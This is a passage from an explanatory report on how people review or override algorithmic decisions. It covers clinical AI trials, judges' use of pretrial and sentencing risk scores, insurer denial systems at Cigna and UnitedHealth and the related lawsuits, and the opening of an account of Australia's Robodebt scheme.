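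### Trials that also scored the AI alone

A 2024 trial led by Goh, which Sánchez also reviews, gave 50 doctors six complex written cases. Some doctors used their normal reference materials, and others also had GPT-4, then a leading language model. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial couldn't establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. They seem unlikely to have refused outright to take advice from a machine. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which another 50 doctors answered four questions about a patient with chest pain and could revise their answers after getting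 advice from GPT-4. The patient was played by a white man in one group and a Black woman in the other. The doctors' scores rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second. For two of the questions, the researchers showed them an answer GPT-4 had already given, so they didn't have to work out what to ask. But the experiment used only one case and had no comparison group that revised its answers without GPT-4.

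*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 one but gave the doctors a more structured way of working with GPT-4. GPT-4 gave its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's and listed where they agreed and disagreed. The researchers randomly assigned 70 doctors to see GPT-4's assessment either before or after giving their own.

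| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The doctors now trailed the AI alone by two to five points, a gap small enough to be due to chance, compared with 16 points in 2024. The preprint, Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), gives two reasons for caution. The score without AI comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the AI's opinion second, so part of their seven-point gain may come from reconsidering the case. The score for the AI alone comes from only 30 responses. The sessions took place in December 2024 and January 2025, and newer models would probably score higher.

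Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first and doctors who formed their own first did not differ significantly in overall score, although the trial was too small to detect a three-point gap reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. This is surprising, because forming an opinion first should protect a doctor from being anchored by the AI's.

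This may be partly because the doctor's answers anchored the AI. It was told to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it could already see them when it gave its second opinion. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list included all three diagnoses that a doctor had given for the same case only 3% of the time. Withholding the doctor's answers from the AI is a safer way to get an independent second opinion than telling the AI to ignore them.

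None of these trials shows doctors with an AI clearly outperforming the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, also found no consistent advantage over the AI alone, which fits the pooled averages from other fields.

### When the program is rarely wrong

The best evidence that automation bias does little damage comes from a trial of a program that reads lung tissue. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists each diagnose 658 cases twice, once with the program's help and once without it, with a four-week break in between. Their accuracy was 91.7% with the program and 83.2% without it. In 477 of the 5,264 pairs of readings, the pathologist was wrong without the program and right with it. The reverse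 happened in only 32 pairs, or 0.6%.

That 0.6% is so low mainly because the program was hardly ever wrong. It showed a wrong prediction in only 120 readings. The pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those and the right one in 26. Pathologists therefore caught 22% of the program's errors, a smaller share than the doctors who used CORA caught.

The program didn't cause most of the 93 errors, since in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without it. The pathologist had therefore been right alone in at most 39 of the 120 readings. In 12 of these, or at least 31%, the pathologist adopted the program's wrong prediction. The doctors who used CORA gave up a right answer in 35% of the comparable cases. The two trials measured this differently, and a pathologist may simply judge the same slide differently a month later. Still, the low overall figure for harm is compatible with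 pathologists being about as easy to mislead as the other doctors.

The same counts imply that the program alone was right 97.7% of the time, six percentage points more often than the pathologists who used it, so their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected. This doesn't show that a hospital could do without pathologists, because the trial covered only four narrow questions, such as whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there. A pathologist at work may notice something outside those questions.

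Large trials with real patients show that doctors can do better with AI than without it. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, so the lighter workload doesn't seem to have led radiologists to miss more cancers. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so its results don't show how much the radiologists contributed.

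### Whether doctors lose the skill to review

Colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, now provides some evidence for testing Bainbridge's worry that automation erodes the skill reviewers need. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. In one randomised trial that Sánchez cites, it raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

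Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without the AI after getting used to it. They compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). In the later period, the doctors were still using AI for other patients.

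The drop is big enough to matter, but the design can't show that the AI caused it. Nobody assigned patients at random, and the two periods fell at different times of year. The patients may also have differed. For example, if staff tended to use the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but that wouldn't remove every such difference. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings. Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have been less attentive when it was off rather than less skilled.

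The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
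|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between the patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. The AI had helped the less experienced doctors only while it was on. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often at the end than at the start, five found them more often, and two about as often.

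Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have done worse because they were still using AI for other patients, and that the effect fades once the AI is gone. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors lost little skill because they never relied much on the AI, which didn't raise their detection rate. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two-year trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did no more than 25 examinations each in the last period.

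The two results are also more compatible than they look, because the Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise. Its 95% interval includes a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the drop in Poland.

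## Judges who override risk scores

American judges disagree with their risk-scoring programs far more often than the Catalan officials who use RisCanvi do. In one large city, judges overrode 18% of a program's recommendations, and about nine in ten of the judges predicted defendants' behaviour less accurately than the program did.

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. In large American cities, the hearing lasts two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025). The judge can keep the defendant in jail or release them, with or without conditions such as cash bail or a curfew. Most courts now give the judge a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or get arrested again.

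*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases from a mid-Atlantic city. The city's program adds up points for things like prior convictions, pending charges and age at first arrest, then converts them into two scores from one to six, one for missing court and one for new arrests. It recommends jail when the new-arrest score is six, which happens in 16% of cases. The judge sees the scores on a report that also lists facts the program doesn't use, such as the defendant's address, the details of the charge and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, where the defendant appears by video and the judge rarely asks a question.

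Of the defendants the program would have released, 12% stayed in jail, and of those it would have jailed, 54% went free. Angelova and colleagues count both as overrides, including cases where the defendant couldn't pay bail. If the program would have released a defendant, but the judge sets bail at $5,000 and the defendant can't find the usual 10% deposit, that counts as an override even if the judge thought the defendant could afford $500.

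### Outcomes that nobody can see

To judge whether an override was right, researchers need to know how the defendant would behave if released. They can look up whether someone came to court when a judge releases a person the program would have jailed, but they can't observe this when a judge jails a person the program would have released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The share of judges who did worse than the program could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all or none of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved.

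Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's system for assigning judges. About 60 judges rotate through its shifts, so defendants are assigned to them almost at random and each judge sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. If a judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be an estimate of the rate for the whole group. No judge was quite that lenient, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a straight line through the points and extended it to 100%. This gave an estimate that 14.7% of defendants would misbehave if the court released everyone. The researchers repeated this for defendants below each score to estimate how the program would do at different release rates.

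They then compared each judge with the program at the judge's own release rate:

effect of a judge's overrides = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the judge had released the same number of people in order of risk score, lowest first

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them misbehave. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have misbehaved, the judge's overrides led to three more defendants misbehaving without increasing the number released. The comparison uses the same release rate for the judge and the program because a judge may override the program simply to release more people than its designers wanted, which is a disagreement about policy. If that judge otherwise ranks defendants as the program does, the comparison would show no additional misbehavior from the overrides.

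### Nine judges in ten

By this measure, 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the program. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues give the same 90% in the abstract of the journal version.

About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. This figure is much less certain than the 90% figure. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 42% to 97%, while the interval for the 90% figure starts at about 78%.

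Money bail is one explanation for how judges with relevant information can do worse than chance. Bail sorts people by whether they can pay, so it can keep a harmless person without savings in jail and free a riskier one whose family can pay. For defendants with the same score, the judges who underperformed the program set money bail about ten percentage points more often than the other judges, and their results were particularly bad when they set it.

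The straight line is the method's main weakness. Angelova and colleagues also tried a version that extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and then assumed the best or the worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the program. The program was fairly crude, and when they replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

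### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges beat the program. Because the estimates for individual judges are noisy, Angelova and colleagues divided them into a group that probably did worse than the program and a smaller group that more likely did better. Misconduct was 3.5 percentage points higher than under the program in the weaker group and 1.5 points lower in the stronger one. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so the difference wasn't just luck.

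The two groups overrode the program about equally often, so a court couldn't find its best judges by counting overrides. They also gave similar weight to the facts the program used, such as whether the defendant was on probation. They seem to have differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts risk well. They were also more willing to release people whom a pretrial officer had flagged as a threat, even though that flag does predict misconduct. The stronger judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions instead of money bail.

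The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they had a case in which someone out awaiting trial had been arrested for murder or another serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. The difference between the groups is only borderline significant. Across all judges, though, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and barely moved for white defendants, which is hard to defend as a judgment about risk.

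Many of the weaker judges' mistakes came from inconsistency. Angelova and colleagues built a model of how these judges usually treated the facts the program used. If the judges had followed that model, most of the gap between their performance and the program's would have disappeared. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a similar result from an earlier bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a model trained to imitate the judges did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves.

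The researchers tested eight characteristics that might predict which judges will be good at overriding risk scores. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this was the only significant result of the eight, so it could easily be due to chance. Experience made no clear difference.

### Could the judges have wanted something else?

In these results, an override counts as bad if it leads to more missed court dates and arrests. But a judge who releases a single mother so that her children don't go into care may know that she is likely to miss a hearing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem: a judge's decision doesn't show what the judge predicted.

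The problem is smaller for bail than for most decisions, because the law in this city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also checked other aims judges might have had. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by the harm it does to society, 91% of judges did worse than the program. The judges who predicted better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the weaker judges' results.

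Mercy could explain why so many judges did worse than chance only if they favoured people who are riskier than average. Favouring people for reasons unrelated to risk would move judges' results towards those of random release, but not past them. Many judges are lenient with young defendants, who are riskier than average, but the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues looked at defendants of different ages separately. They ran the same check for race, education and the seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the program. They didn't check family circumstances, so some overrides that look like mistakes may have been acts of mercy that the law doesn't allow.

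### Sentencing and the young

At sentencing, the law allows a judge to consider how much punishment a defendant deserves and whether prison would ruin their prospects, as well as the risk of another crime.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines a program that Virginia introduced statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The state wanted to divert the 25% with the lowest risk from prison or jail to a milder sentence, usually probation. If a defendant's score was low enough, a ticked box on the front page of the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment.

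Judges followed this recommendation in 44% of cases. One judge, explaining why he or she ignored the score, told other researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." The ticked box had some effect, because people who only just qualified for it were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who only just missed it. But this gap was widest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. The novelty may have worn off, or judges may have tried the score and found that it didn't help.

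The defendant's age accounts for some of the overrides. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while having gone to prison or jail five or more times as an adult added only nine. This weighting makes sense as a prediction because young people reoffend more, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Judges diverted defendants under 23 six to seven percentage points more often than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence.

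After the program began, defendants under 23 became four percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. So overrides kept many young people out of prison or jail, which may be one reason they found no robust evidence that the program reduced reoffending.

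Suppose the program gives a 20-year-old shoplifter a high risk score, mostly because of age, and the judge chooses probation. If the shoplifter steals again, data on reoffending will make the override look like an error. But the judge may have expected another theft and still thought a year in prison was too harsh for a 20-year-old. Reoffending rates alone can't settle whether the judge was right, because that is a moral question.

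This defence works only if the judge knows what is in the score. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with their risk tool. A judge who assumes that a high score reflects a bad criminal record might give a 20-year-old a longer sentence because the defendant's age raised the score, even while believing that youth should count in the defendant's favour.

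Not every override was lenient. In their online appendix, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) compare defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence. Defendants under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants did, and women got sentences about 12% shorter than men did. Black defendants got sentences about 13% longer than others did. Facts missing from the records might explain some of the racial gap, but a second risk estimate that took race into account did not explain it.

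Virginia's records can't show which overrides were made for good reasons. Judges had to give written reasons for any sentence outside the state's guidelines, but the ticked box only widened the range of sentences that counted as within them, so a judge who ignored it didn't have to explain why.

The judges also lost little by ignoring this particular score. When one person reoffended and another didn't, the one who reoffended had the higher score only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built a more sophisticated model with more information, and it reached 59%.

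### A trial that randomised the score

Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of risk scores in a working court and analysed it in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). They randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial program. The judge then decided whether to release the defendant on a signature or demand cash bail.

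Randomisation avoids much of the missing-outcome problem. Suppose 2,000 defendants are randomly split into two equal groups, and judges see the score only for the first group. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released on a signature. If 620 people in the first group get a signature release and behave well, compared with 600 in the second, researchers can estimate that showing judges the score spared about 20 people unnecessary bail, without knowing who those 20 are.

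According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges in the real trial followed the score's recommendation about 70% of the time, but seeing it made no significant difference to how often they made each kind of mistake. With 1,891 cases, the trial could have missed a change of three or four percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the decisions judges made without the score to the program's recommendations. The program did worse, recommending cash bail for more people who would have behaved well without it. This need not contradict the more favorable result from Angelova and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues made their program release as many people as each judge did, which tests only how well it ranks defendants. The trial tested the recommendations as they stood, and a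 program that ranks people well can still recommend bail for too many of them. A judge who overrides such a program may be correcting for a threshold that is too low.

### Have risk scores turned judges into rubber stamps?

Some lawyers worry that automation bias will make judges defer to risk scores, as it sometimes makes doctors defer to a wrong diagnosis. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. The override rates support this conclusion, since a judge who always followed the program wouldn't release half of the people it recommends jailing. In Virginia, the score's influence also shrank over time, whereas growing complacency should have increased it.

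The evidence for small effects is weaker than it sounds, though. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk tools. That is a large effect if it's real, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Nearly all of the research is American, and it covers only a few programs.

A recommendation can also matter a lot in close cases, even if judges ignore it in many others. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges got a recommendation in some bail cases and not in others. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who can point to the program if someone they released commits a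 crime.

Virginia's second risk score, for sex offenders, could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, but sentences for rape became about 24% shorter after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac think the most likely reason is that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score. Several Virginia judges gave them the same explanation.

Elections seem to make judges more willing to follow risk scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. These judges could evidently follow the program when they wanted to, and they did so when they might have lost their jobs for releasing the wrong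 person.

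## Insurance doctors who sign denials in batches

Judges can override a risk score because they have the case file and the authority to disagree with the program, but an insurance doctor with the same authority may never open the file. Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, doctors have handled some of these claims by signing denials prepared by a program called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis").

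After treating a patient, a doctor or clinic bills Cigna, giving one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's PxDx program compares the codes with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure medically necessary. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the program puts the claim in a queue, and a medical director (a doctor employed by the insurer) signs the denial along with many others. The patient gets a letter with the director's signature.

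ProPublica and The Capitol Forum revealed the system in March 2023. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed denials without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

In an ordinary review, a nurse screens the claim and then a medical director examines it. This can cost the insurer a few hundred dollars per denial. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped design PxDx, told ProPublica that for cheap tests it had cost less to pay the bill than to review it. With PxDx, Cigna could refuse those claims without paying for the review. By Muney's account, Cigna's designers left out reading the claims from the start because it was too expensive, whereas reviewers in the benefit office described earlier checked less as they got used to a reliable program.

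### How long the doctors spent

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, a batch of 50 takes a minute and 300,000 denials take 100 hours. The average comes from internal Cigna documents, and ProPublica didn't publish the calculation behind it, so it isn't clear what counted as time spent on a claim. If the average is the time spent on batches divided by the number of claims in them, the doctors may not have looked at most claims individually.

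The number of denials per doctor is more informative, because it doesn't depend on how anyone measured the time. An internal spreadsheet showed that one medical director handled 121,000 PxDx claims in January and February 2022, and former Cigna doctors said these figures were denials. Working eight hours a day on these claims for 40 days, the director would have had less than ten seconds for each. At five minutes each, the claims would have taken about five years of full-time work. Cigna did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

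### Cigna's answer

Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment for about 50 common, low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests, which it covers only for certain diagnoses. The program automatically pays 94% of these claims, and its denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna claims. The review happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it. Clinics in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient when Cigna refuses to pay, and they can resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code or appeal.

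Cigna also says the program only sorts codes and involves no algorithms or AI, and that Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, uses a similar process. The savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the health plans, and the medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't give another. It said directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

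Some of this is persuasive. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that went through PxDx, the program paid another 4.7 million in the same two months without making anyone wait for a doctor. But Cigna could pay matching claims quickly and still have doctors read the files of the others. PxDx also didn't speed up payment for every procedure on its list. Before Cigna added a test for nerve damage, it was paying every claim for that test without review. In 2014, when Cigna was considering the change, officials expected it to produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, according to a company presentation that ProPublica obtained.

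The comparison with Medicare is also incomplete because, as ProPublica notes, Medicare's system automatically blocks wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject them on medical grounds. Cigna replies that its process is more generous, because a clinic can discuss the denial with a medical director. Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. Even if directors gained nothing from the denials themselves, they could clear their cases fastest by signing every proposed denial.

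Giving the doctors more time would not have solved the problem by itself. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay. A director who spent ten minutes comparing the codes with the policy would probably still have denied the claim, because the reasons for the test were in van Terheyden's medical record, not in the codes. Like the students in Zurich who adjusted a model's predictions, a reviewer who has only the information the program used has little chance of catching its errors.

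Reading a patient's record doesn't guarantee a good decision either. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

### What the courts have decided about PxDx

The main ruling so far is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), in a proposed class action that Cigna customers brought in July 2023. Cigna had asked Judge Dale Drozd to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a breach of the law, so Drozd did not decide whether Cigna's doctors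 had read the claims.

The plaintiffs say their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors signed off on the denials. Drozd held that the plans could not reasonably mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". If doctors spend 1.2 seconds on each request, he added, they can't even oversee the algorithm.

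Drozd let the plaintiffs go ahead with their claims that Cigna breached its duty to plan members and broke a California law. Under that law, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny care as medically unnecessary. But Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. A denial may still be correct under the plan even if nobody reviewed it, so proving that the review was a sham would not prove that Cigna owed a particular patient anything.

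The court did weigh evidence on one point. It found no genuine dispute that PxDx had played no part in the denials of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial comes with a specific kind of letter. These three never got one, and they had no evidence to contradict the officer's statement. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a wider problem for patients, who struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claims when the insurer says it didn't.

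Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). The two sides were still gathering evidence later that month, when they reported in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In the same filing, they proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by October 29. The court had set the trial for November 30, 2027. A second proposed class action over PxDx, in Connecticut, was also still at the evidence stage, and how carefully the doctors read the claims remained unresolved.

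### Staff who allegedly weren't free to disagree

The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's program nH Predict concerns another way of making review nominal. The program estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital and gives a target date for sending the patient home. A wrong decision based on nH Predict could end payment while the patient still needs care, whereas PxDx affects who pays for treatment that has already happened. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in a fall at the age of 91. Plaintiffs who paid for further care themselves allegedly spent up to $70,000, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances in federal court*.

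The news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers had set a goal for clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the program predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, an employee could give one patient an extra week only by sending others home earlier. The plaintiffs, drawing on STAT's reporting, also allege that UnitedHealth disciplined and fired employees who didn't follow the program. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the program only as a guide.

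These remain allegations. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The plaintiffs rely on plan documents stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions, according to Chipman and Graham's *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the program to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's page on *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. The order lets the plaintiffs look for proof but doesn't mean the court has seen any. In September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth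 amend its defense and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts.

If the allegations in both cases are true, the two companies' reviewers caught almost none of the programs' errors, but for different reasons. Cigna's doctors could have rejected the program's output but lacked the time and information to know when they should. UnitedHealth's staff may have known their patients' condition well and still followed the program to keep their jobs, in which case more time per file would not have helped.

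### What appeals can show

The Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of denials that were reversed when patients appealed. But very few patients appeal. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, and the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Cigna alleges that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims.

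Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and 45 of them win. The reversal rate is 90%, but the appeals have exposed only 45 wrong denials out of 1,000. If the other 950 denials were all correct, the insurer's error rate is 4.5%. If they were all wrong, it is 99.5%. More generally, if a share *r* of denials leads to an appeal and a share *v* of those appeals succeeds, then:

*rv* ≤ share of all denials that were wrong ≤ *rv* + (1 − *r*)

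If every appeal reaches the right result and 0.2% of denials are appealed, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%. The reversal rate is therefore almost no help in estimating how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

Patients who appeal are probably not typical. Those with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate for all denials. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or would rather pay $350 than argue for seven months, so an insurer can't cite a low appeal rate as evidence that patients accept its decisions. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who wasn't involved in PxDx, told ProPublica that denying everything and waiting for appeals would make financial sense for an insurer.

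A denial can be overturned on appeal even if the first reviewer was careful. Cigna says its directors overturn denials when an appeal brings new information that shows the treatment was necessary. To estimate the error rate for all denials, independent doctors would have to read the full records for a random sample of them, including those that nobody appealed.

### What the law requires of the doctor

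The California law in the Cigna case specifies who may deny a claim, but the provision at issue doesn't specify what that person has to read. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a physician or other competent professional to decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. It forbids an AI, algorithm or other software tool to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The law covers reviews both before and after treatment. Cigna (2025) denies in its answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is an algorithm, but this would make little difference under SB 1120, because PxDx is plainly a software tool.

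Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, targets batch signing more directly. It requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Since 2024, federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run Medicare plans at issue in the nH Predict lawsuit, have required insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history and doctors' recommendations. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. Federal officials have told insurers that they may use a program to predict how long a patient will need care but may not end care based on the prediction alone. In January 2026, the government began a pilot called WISeR in six states, in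 which private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the savings from refusals.

Drozd held that federal benefits law does not displace California's physician rule for insured plans, but states generally can't apply their insurance laws to plans in which the employer pays workers' medical claims itself and hires an insurer only to process them. Those plans cover most Americans with insurance through work. Neither the state laws nor the federal rules set a minimum time per file or a maximum caseload, so a regulator who suspects that a doctor is opening records without reading them would need the insurer's internal logs to check.

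## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the removal of caseworkers' checks

Unlike Cigna, which had doctors sign its denials, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits with as few officials as possible. Under its scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and became known as Robodebt, a program compared tax records with benefit records, calculated what people supposedly owed and billed them.

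The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. The overview of the inquiry's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how officials looked for overpayments before the scheme began.

People on Australian income support report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. Employers report each person's annual pay to the tax office. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared the two for years. Each year its officers picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the person to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay information.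 The department might demand money only after these checks.

| | Before | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 reviews a year | About 20,000 letters a week |
| Who had to find the missing facts | An officer | The recipient |
| Averaging of income | In limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic, unless the recipient gave other information that the department accepted |
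| Period | One year at a time | Several years at once, going back about five years |

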